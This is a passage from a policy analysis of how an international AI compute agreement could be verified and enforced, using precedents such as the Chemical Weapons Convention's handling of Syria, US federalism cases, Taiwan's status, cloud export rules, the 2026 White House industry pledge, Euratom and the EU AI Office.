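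In June 2026 Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new Director-General told the Conference in November of "important progress".

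The Council had already restored Syria's rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Syria had not met the original condition, which was to complete everything on the 2020 list, but in November 2025 the Conference had let the Council take account of partial progress. This was a sensible way to treat a government that was helping to uncover its predecessor's weapons, but it also means that members can relax a penalty's conditions when politics change.

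The gaps that OPCW inspectors had complained about in the Syrian case turned out to hide real bombs and rockets. That makes it hard to accept the claim Russia's representative made to the Security Council in September, that the OPCW had politicised the case and dragged it out for over ten years. But the inspectors could not prove what was hidden without the old programme's staff and archives. An AI inspectorate could seek similar evidence earlier by protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to keep records.

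Evidence disappeared even under the cooperative government. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed an inspection for security reasons, and the OPCW advised the authorities to leave the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

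### When a company hides a training run from its government

Suppose an AI agreement copied these procedures. A developer uses 10,000 H100 chips for a secret training run but tells its government it is using them to answer customers' questions. The government believes this and passes the false declaration to the inspectorate.

The company has broken national law, but it is less clear whether its government has broken the agreement. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private firm's conduct if it directed, controlled or later adopted that conduct, and otherwise only for its own failures. A government would have a good defence if it had passed a proper law, checked its companies with reasonable care and corrected the declaration once it learned the truth, but not if it had never checked.

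The defence also ends if the government discovers the run and lets it finish. In 1980, the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The court found that the militants' initial attack was not Iran's own act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders approved it and kept it going.

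An agreement could instead hold a state responsible for every forbidden run on its territory, however careful the state had been. The other parties then wouldn't have to argue about who knew what. But a government that would be blamed either way has less reason to report a violation it discovers, and more reason to help the company cover it up. The chemical approach, which allows for honest mistakes, seems better here.

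Only the home government can fine the company, withdraw its licence or prosecute its managers. Other states can pressure the company through their own laws, for example by blocking chip sales to it. The inspectorate can only report what it found.

Speed is the larger problem. At 40 per cent of peak performance, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The table shows how far the hidden run would get if the deadlines for chemical weapons applied.

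| Step in the chemical system | Time allowed or taken | Compute performed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors enter the site after notice of a challenge inspection | Up to 5 days | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The Council passes on an answer to a request for clarification | Up to 12 days | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| A state can ask for a special session of the Conference | 60 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Syria's deadline of 2020 expires | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |
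| The Conference suspends Syria's rights, counted from the Council's demand | 286 days | 9.9 × 10^25 |

The run would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in 289 days. With a limit of 10^26, the Chemical Weapons Convention's clarification procedure would be fast enough to stop a run that inspectors noticed early. With a limit of 10^24, even a challenge inspection could arrive too late, so the agreement would have to rely on permanent monitoring of large clusters to prevent the run.

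The remedy also changes once a training run is finished. Inspectors could watch a company delete the model, but they would not know whether someone had kept a copy, whereas those who watched Syria destroy 42 bombs could be sure that those bombs no longer existed.

### When the government helps to hide it

If the government knows about the run, perhaps because it wants the model for its armed forces, the false declaration is the state's own breach, and careful legislation does not excuse it. The company may have broken national law, but domestic authorities will not prosecute it. An employee who reveals the run might go to prison for disclosing a state secret.

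Inspectors would depend on this same government for visas, escorts and entry to the building. Refusing a challenge inspection would itself be a breach. The other members would then know that the government had something to hide, but not what, and it might plausibly claim to be protecting an unrelated military secret.

Losing a vote at an international organisation would hardly trouble a major AI power. Referral to the Security Council would achieve little if the accused were the United States or China, because each can veto a resolution. Permanent members can also use the veto to protect an ally, as Russia did in November 2017 when it blocked the renewal of the joint UN–OPCW body that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks.

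The other parties would have to impose any serious penalties. They could stop selling chips or chipmaking equipment to the violator, or shut its companies out of their data centres. Under the law of treaties, a serious breach can also entitle them to suspend their own obligations. In an agreement between two rivals, the threat of suspension would probably be the main deterrent, since the other side would no longer have to restrain itself. But suspension is a drastic step, because it may end the agreement.

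A hidden run on the same cluster would take 29 days to reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP. An agreement with that limit might therefore need deadlines roughly like these:

| Step | If the company acts alone | If its government helps | Deadline after the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and saved models | The government orders it | Inspectors rely on sealed records made beforehand | A few hours |
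| Enter the data centre | National officials, with inspectors | Inspectors, under a right to a challenge inspection | 2 days |
| Stop the run | The government orders it | Other states can only threaten penalties | 5 days |
| Decide who is responsible | The Council judges the government, and a national court the company | The Council, without the accused state's vote | 30 days |
| Impose a penalty | The home government | Other states, under measures they agreed in advance | Straight after the decision |

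The OPCW's Council could not work this fast on a contested case. Extending the voting rule for challenge inspections to penalties could speed it up. If a state refused inspectors entry, chip deliveries to it would stop after two days unless three-quarters of the other members voted to continue them. Governments would find such a penalty much harder to accept than an inspection, since a mistake could cost their companies billions.

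### Inspections without an accuser

Much of the delay comes from waiting for a government to make an accusation. Speaking about Sudan in March 2026, the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers based on anomalies in monitoring data. These would avoid this wait, and no state would have to reveal its intelligence or risk a diplomatic quarrel.

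If each of the 567 discrepancies in the chemical trade figures had triggered an inspection, the OPCW would have needed almost three times as many inspections as it carried out that year, most of them probably to sort out paperwork.

The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose software checks 500 data centres once a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. That gives about 183 false alarms a year. If there are also two real violations and the software catches both, only about 1 per cent of the alarms are genuine. Inspectors could avoid most visits by checking records first. If operators had to produce their job logs within a day, and those logs explained 95 per cent of the false alarms, inspectors would make about 11 visits a year and find violations on two of them. However, a skilled violator might also produce logs that satisfied the inspectors.

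The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection based on its own data, without waiting for a member state to complain. In 1992 its analysis of North Korean plutonium did not match what the country had declared, and in February 1993 it asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request still carried political risk, which fell on the agency's leadership instead of on an accusing state. The agency has not demanded a special inspection of an unwilling state since.

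A fixed formula would at least spare officials that choice, and frequent use would make each visit less insulting. In the United States, it might also let officials make these visits under an administrative warrant, which is easier to obtain than a criminal one. But visiting a company because of an alarm looks more like an accusation than choosing one at random, so Congress would have to write the formula into the statute, and courts might still object.

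Automatic triggers seem worth having for declared data centres, provided that the first response is a demand for records and that inspectors also make random visits. The formula would have to be partly secret, or operators would learn to stay just below its thresholds, but governments are unlikely to accept a secret formula that sends foreign inspectors to their companies. A compromise would be to publish the kinds of anomaly that count and let a small group of experts from rival states set the exact thresholds. None of this would help with an undeclared data centre that supplies no monitoring data, so a government would still have to make an accusation to have one inspected.

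## How can an agreement reach provinces, US states and territories outside it?

A government that joins a treaty answers for its whole territory, including the parts that other authorities run. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, forbids a state to use its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Suppose an American state turned inspectors away from a computing centre it owned. The United States would be in breach, and it could not plead that its Constitution divides power between Washington and the states. (The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law.)

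Article 27 settles who is responsible, but it doesn't guarantee inspectors access to a site. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, because Congress had passed no law implementing the ruling. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August, and the international court later found the United States in breach. An AI inspectorate could also win its legal argument too late, long after an operator had erased the evidence on its chips.

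### What Congress can do under a treaty

Congress has wide power to pass the missing law. In 1916 the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, signed a treaty to protect migratory birds. Federal trial courts had struck down an earlier statute on bird hunting as an intrusion on the states. Congress passed a new one in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued the federal game warden who enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the statute 7–2 in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute needed to carry it out, even one that Congress could not have passed without the treaty. He added that the birds might be in another state the next day, so no single state could protect them.

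A prosecution under the chemical weapons statute also tested this power. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought a second toxic chemical on Amazon, and went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with using a chemical weapon, under the 1998 Act. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and received six years in prison.

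In *Bond v. United States*, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn a chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that courts should not read a federal statute as taking over ordinary local crime unless Congress has clearly said so, and that Congress had not done so in the 1998 Act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who thought of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. He added that the convention is "agnostic" about whether state or federal authorities enforce it.

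The Court therefore left *Missouri v. Holland* in place without endorsing it. Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Justice Thomas, wanted to abandon it. He thought the 1998 Act plainly covered what Bond did and was unconstitutional for that reason. In his view, Congress may help the president make treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but a treaty gives Congress no new power to legislate at home.

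An AI statute could avoid most of this dispute. Prosecutors in Bond's case had given up the argument that Congress's power over interstate commerce supported the charge. Chips, cloud services and models are traded across state lines, so Congress could use that power to regulate large data centres and wouldn't need *Missouri v. Holland*. The statute should still say expressly that it covers sites owned by states and universities. A cluster of 10,000 chips is far from the household uses of chemicals that raised concern in Bond's case, but a low threshold could eventually cover equipment in a local school or hospital, and judges would look for clear wording there.

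The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. The federal government could send its own staff to inspect a data centre in Sacramento, but it could not require California's staff to do so.

Canada's federal government has less power to implement treaties. In the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, Britain's Privy Council, then Canada's highest court, held that signing a treaty gives the Canadian parliament no new power over provincial matters. Parliament can ban dangerous training runs under its criminal law power, but an agreement that also regulated property or local business might need matching provincial laws. Some provinces also own the electricity companies that decide which data centres to supply.

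### What American states and cities control

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. No federal statute gives the US government a comparable power to demand this information. The office can pass the reports to the federal government, but the law does not provide for sharing them with an international body. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. If a treaty's reporting form differed from both states' forms, a company might have to describe one incident in three ways, and the treaty's inspectorate would have to work out whether the reports matched.

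State and local governments also control land use, most electricity connections and many pollution permits. In 2025, for example, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, issued a permit for 15 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. An inspector can use such permit files to estimate how much power a site can draw, even if the company has declared nothing.

Local voters have started to use these powers. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. These measures restrict construction, so they limit compute only if the developer can't build somewhere else. They could also hinder an agreement, because some verification proposals rely on jointly guarded data centres, which would need land, power and permits too.

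### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

A valid federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that conflict with it. Congress had passed no statute pre-empting state AI laws by 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed a year of attempts by other means. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

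The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. *Medellín* supports its argument about the president. In that case, a presidential order to the Texas courts failed because no statute authorized it. But pressure on a state can work without a court ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its act with a weaker law based on notices, before any judge had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original act.

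Congress has moved slowly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a first draft of the proposal by Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. In July they joined in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee by mid-September had reached the House floor.

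As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers in those three areas. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version has a better chance than it had in the summer. It would leave California free to adopt an international standard before the federal government did, though someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law was stricter when they differed.

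Pre-emption matters for diplomacy because the American and Chinese presidents might make an AI agreement without a Senate vote. The Supreme Court has sometimes let such agreements override state law. In 2003, it struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance that conflicted with agreements the president had made with European governments. After *Medellín*, though, basing a right of inspection on the president's signature alone would be risky.

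### Provinces and local incentives in China

China is a unitary state, so no constitutional doctrine stops the central government from overruling a province. Enforcing an agreement is still difficult because provinces and cities own some of the machines, approve the building of others and profit from both. A company owned by the government of Guizhou, a poor south-western province with many data centres, has run Apple's iCloud service in mainland China since 2018. Beijing decides where the national computing hubs go, but provincial and city authorities handle much of the approval for land, construction and energy use.

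Local officials gain from growth, investment and prestige, so those who have helped to build up an AI company have a reason to warn it of an inspection, delay the visit or tidy the records first. Officials in Xi'an did something similar in 2016, when they blocked air pollution monitors with cotton to lower the readings. The economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35 per cent immediately after China's central government automated pollution monitoring in cities. The central government also sent its own inspection teams into the provinces, bypassing local officials.

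The experience with pollution monitors suggests that readings from electricity meters and network taps should go straight to Beijing and the international inspectorate, bypassing provincial offices. This would not help if the central government wanted to hide a training run, but it would keep many people with smaller reasons to cheat from handling the readings.

Local managers might also exaggerate how much their chips are used. Chinese cities backed so many AI computing centres in 2023 and 2024 that press reports described much of the new capacity as idle. If a manager justified a subsidy by telling Beijing that idle chips were busy, China's declaration would be false even though the manager had no secret run to hide. Inspectors who asked to rerun a sample of the supposed work would discover the lie, and would then have to establish that the motive was only money.

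### Override, delegation and matching

| Approach | How it works | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National override | One national law covers every site, including those that states, provinces and cities own | Inspectors deal with one government and one set of definitions | National officials still depend on local permit files and goodwill |
| Delegated inspection | State or provincial agencies count chips and check meters to a common standard | Local staff know the sites and can reach them quickly | An agency may protect a local company, and foreign governments have to trust one more body |
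| Voluntary matching | A state or province writes the treaty's standards into its own law | It can start before the national government joins | It covers only some places, and gives foreign inspectors no treaty right to enter |

Of these approaches, only national override can guarantee access, so the right of entry and the penalty for refusal should be based on it. The United States already does this for chemical plants through the 1998 Act, which covers states as well as companies.

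National governments could delegate some of the routine work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has agreements with about 40 states under which state agencies license most medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. The commission still regulates nuclear reactors itself. A federal AI authority could similarly leave inventories of smaller clusters to the states and accompany international inspectors to the largest ones. Because of *Printz*, the states would have to volunteer, probably in return for money. In China, delegation would give the work to the officials with the strongest reasons to overlook violations, so central inspectors would be the better choice.

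States and provinces can voluntarily match an international agreement's rules, and climate policy offers a precedent. California and the Canadian province of Quebec linked their carbon markets, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's challenge to the link. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for a compact with a foreign power, but California can copy an international standard into its own law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there, so California could require them to file the declarations a treaty calls for even if the United States stayed out. This would be a useful stopgap, but Congress could override it by statute, and California has no authority over federal laboratories or developers with no connection to the state.

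### The ban on trading with non-members

A country that stays out of an agreement has no duty to obey it, and members can only put it at a disadvantage for staying out. The CWC does this by restricting trade. Under the annex text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, members may transfer Schedule 2 chemicals only among themselves. The ban took effect in April 2000, three years after the convention came into force. Until then, members could sell these chemicals to an outside country only if it certified what they were for, who would use them and that nobody would pass them on.

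An ink maker in a non-member country therefore can't legally buy thiodiglycol from a German supplier. Its government can solve the problem by joining, which also means accepting inspections. Membership grew from 87 states in April 1997 to 193 today, but it is hard to say how much of this growth the ban caused, because governments had other reasons to join.

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel signed it in 1993 and has a large chemical industry, but still has not ratified it after more than 25 years of a ban on trading some chemicals with non-members. Lost trade seems to be a weak incentive for a government that believes its security is at stake, as the United States and China both do with AI.

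A similar ban in an AI agreement would cover advanced chips, the machines that make them, and rented computing time. It could do more damage than the chemical ban because few countries can make advanced chips. For the same reason, it would work only if the main suppliers were inside the agreement, and the most important chip manufacturer is in Taiwan.

### Taiwan

Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention because only states can become members, and the United Nations and most governments recognise the People's Republic as the only representative of China. Beijing claims Taiwan but doesn't control it, so China's membership doesn't give the convention's inspectors access to Taiwanese chemical plants.

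Taiwan's chemical companies bear much of the burden of its exclusion from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They face trade restrictions meant to encourage governments to join, although Taiwan's government isn't allowed to. American export rules treat Taiwan as a non-member, so the Commerce Department generally refuses licences to send Schedule 2 chemicals there. Schedule 3 chemicals can still be exported to Taiwan if its authorities certify their use, and trading partners can accept that certificate without recognising Taiwan as a state.

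If an AI agreement copied the ban word for word, members could not buy advanced chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. American companies would lose their main source of supply, and Taiwan could do nothing to lift the ban. An exemption with no conditions would be nearly as bad, because the inspectorate would lose the best place to count new chips.

A separate agreement might cover a territory outside the main one, as it does for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency when the People's Republic took over China's seat in the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States. The World Trade Organization took a different approach, admitting Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

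An AI inspectorate could make a similar technical agreement with Taiwan's authorities, under which TSMC would report the serial numbers and first buyers of its AI chips and let inspectors check its output. Chips with these records would count as if a member had made them. China would object to any wording that implied that Taiwan is a state. But it would want a reliable count of the chips going to American companies, and TSMC's records would be one of the best sources.

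If China refused, the United States could supply part of the information. Nvidia knows what it orders from TSMC, and American export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Because China would be relying on figures from its main rival, inspectors would need an independent check, such as counting a sample of chips on arrival at American data centres.

### Computing rented across borders

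A developer can rent chips in a country where it owns nothing. For years American export law mostly did not restrict this, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

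A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence.

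The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) doesn't convert this into chips, but the arithmetic is simple:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

One H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

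At 40 per cent of top speed, 760 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days and 10^25 in just over a year, but would need about ten years for 10^26. The threshold would therefore cover any cluster able to train a model at SB 53's limit in a reasonable time. It is far too high for Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which sets a limit of 16 H100s.

The rule also adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so splitting chips among them doesn't avoid the rule. It applies again if an operator later switches existing chips to a covered customer. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to use them for a single run.

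An inspectorate could use some of the records that such rules create. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces the headquarters test for buying chips to a rule from November 2023, so sellers have had several years' practice in finding out who owns their customers. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires some buyers of advanced chips to screen their remote users. The November rule, however, will produce no export records for finished models, because it formally removes an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025.

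The headquarters test suits a country that wants to deny computing power to a rival. For verification, it would work poorly for deciding who should declare a training run, because the customer's government can't let inspectors into a building abroad. If a Chinese developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Singaporean operator, the duties could be divided as follows.

| State | What it would declare or require | What it can give inspectors |
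|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, where the chips are | Declares the site, the chips and the hours each large customer used | Entry to the building, meters and network equipment |
| China, the developer's home | Declares the run, its planned size and its purpose | The developer's code, data and staff |
| Singapore, the operator's home | Requires the operator to keep its bills and hand them over | Company records held in Singapore |
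| United States, the chip designer's home | Reports the serial numbers and first buyers | Nvidia's sales records |

Malaysia should have the main duty, because it controls the site and can stop the run. China's declaration would cover what Malaysia can't see, such as whether the developer was using chips in other countries for the same model. Both declarations should use the same reference number and count chip-hours the same way. Otherwise they could differ as often as the chemical trade figures do.

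Small hosts may need help with this work. A country with one very large data centre could suddenly be responsible for a frontier training run without employing anyone who understands it. The inspectorate could lend it specialists, and the developer's home government could pay for them.

If Malaysia were outside the agreement, nobody would have a duty to open the data centre. China could declare the run, but inspectors could not check the chips. Members would have to forbid their companies to rent more than a small amount of computing power there, much as the CWC bars members from buying Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members. They might allow an exception if the operator agreed by contract to admit inspectors and the host government promised in writing not to stop them.

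## Could companies be bound and inspected directly?

A contract can require a company to admit inspectors to a data centre even if the host country has joined no international agreement. Pledges, European law and a proposal to certify whole countries are other ways to reach companies without needing a national statute for every duty.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Who inspects | After a breach | Who can leave |
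|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, 2026 | Six companies, "morally" | Outside auditors that work with each company | No stated penalty | Any company, at any time |
| Euratom, since 1958 | Nuclear operators in member states | European Commission inspectors | Warning, outside management or loss of nuclear material | A state that leaves the EU |
| European AI Office | Developers that put models on the EU market | Commission staff or experts they appoint | Fines, restriction or recall of the model | A developer that gives up the EU market |
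| Certified jurisdictions (a proposal) | Governments, and companies through them | National regulators, audited by an international body | Loss of trade in chips or AI products | A state that can do without the trade |
| Supply contracts | Buyers of chips, cloud services or insurance | Whoever the contract names | Loss of supply, damages | A buyer with another supplier |

### The White House pledge

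On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of checks:

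1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls from outside.
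4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the text allows for the measures to become law eventually but creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

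The best argument for the pledge is that it is already in place, while Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. It also covers models during training, which the EU's AI Act mostly does not. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was less enthusiastic and told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

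Critics have focused on enforcement. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord names no consequences for a company that ignores it. Sacks said security laws would punish companies for neglect, and safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

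Another weakness is that, under the pledge, an auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to a committee of the company's own directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace those directors. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead. The published text doesn't require anyone to send the findings to the US government or a foreign one, so China gets no evidence from the pledge about what American companies are doing.

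The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can treat a company's false public promise as deception, as it has done with privacy policies. But a company can avoid this by withdrawing the promise before breaking it.

### How pledges fare under competition

Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The company instead promised to publish more about risks, and said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant.

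Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, so the pause commitment was worth more to it than it would have been to most rivals. Competition still outweighed the commitment within two and a half years. Nobody outside the company had a right to object, because Anthropic had not made the promise to any specific party.

OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its own policy in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's weak safeguards could therefore lead another to loosen its own.

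The White House pledge partly removes the problem that Anthropic faced, because Anthropic's main American rivals have made the same promise. Audits also burden a company much less than a pause, so it has less reason to abandon them. But no Chinese developer signed, and the pledge contains no limit on training or release that would seriously test it. A pledge can probably sustain measures that burden a company little, but it is a poor basis for a commitment to stop.

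### Euratom's inspectors

The treaty of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), in force since 1958, puts duties directly on the operators of civil nuclear plants, whether private or public. An operator declares the plant's basic technical features to the European Commission, keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and admits the Commission's inspectors. The Commission also sets detailed rules for each plant in a decision addressed to the operator. Chemical companies, by contrast, are not parties to the facility agreements for their own plants.

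Article 81 of the treaty gives inspectors access at all times to every place, record and person they need to check nuclear material. A state can send officials to accompany them, as long as this does not delay them. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission asks the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. National authorities must then get the inspectors in, so even Euratom ultimately relies on a member state's police.

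If an operator breaks the rules, Article 83 allows the Commission to:

- issue a warning;
- withdraw special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
- put the company under outside management for up to four months, with managers chosen jointly with the company's government;
- take away some or all of its nuclear material.

The last sanction is easier to impose than it sounds, because the Community legally owns the most sensitive nuclear material and operators only have the right to use it. An AI inspectorate would have to own the chips to have the same power.

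The Commission has used these powers sparingly. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel in Lingen, Germany, under outside management for four months after the company mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States. The company sued and lost. In 2006 the Commission formally warned the operator of Sellafield, a British reprocessing site, about poor accounting for nuclear material. Neither operator was hiding a weapons programme, so the cases show that the Commission can discipline a careless company, but they provide little evidence about a government and a company that cheat together.

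Direct powers would help with AI because they can be used quickly. The hidden training run described earlier, on 10,000 H100 chips, would perform about 10^24 FLOP in the three days that the court's president has to decide. The Commission's urgent orders could be even faster.

Few states would grant such powers to an AI inspectorate. Euratom's members had already agreed to share a court and a body of law that overrides their own, and they founded it when most of them had hardly any nuclear industry to protect. The United States would have to let a foreign official choose managers for OpenAI, and China would have to allow it for DeepSeek. In the US, companies would also argue that only American courts and officers can exercise such power over them. Euratom also exempts material assigned to defence. France can separate its weapons plutonium from its power stations, but a similar exemption would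 be hard to apply to AI because the same model may serve an army and an insurance company.

An operator can't leave Euratom while it stays in the nuclear business in a member state, but the state itself can leave. Britain did so in 2020 when it left the EU, and had to build up its own system of nuclear safeguards to replace the Commission's. Its exit was lawful but slow and expensive, and a treaty can do little more than this to keep a state from leaving.

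### What the European AI Office can do

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest thing to a supranational inspector of AI models. It directly supervises any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers' duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

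If the office suspects that an American developer has understated a model's risks, it can first demand documents. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

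The EU's AI Office can use these powers over private companies without a foreign government's agreement each time. But the AI Act's rules on models don't expressly let it enter a developer's premises, as the Commission's competition officials can within the EU. It also has no way to count chips in Texas, and its powers mostly don't cover models that companies use only internally.

The EU's powers over a developer last only as long as the developer wants European customers. In 2024 Meta chose not to release a model that could process images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Large companies would lose a lot of revenue by leaving the market entirely, so most will probably stay and comply. Carrying out a threat to exclude a product would also harm Europeans who rely on it. The threat works well enough for documentation and testing, where compliance costs little, but a company that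 expected a decisive lead from a secret training run might accept losing the European market.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
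2. Each country's own regulator licenses and inspects the companies there.
3. The international body audits the regulator, by looking at its laws, staff and records, and certifies the country if it meets the standards.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

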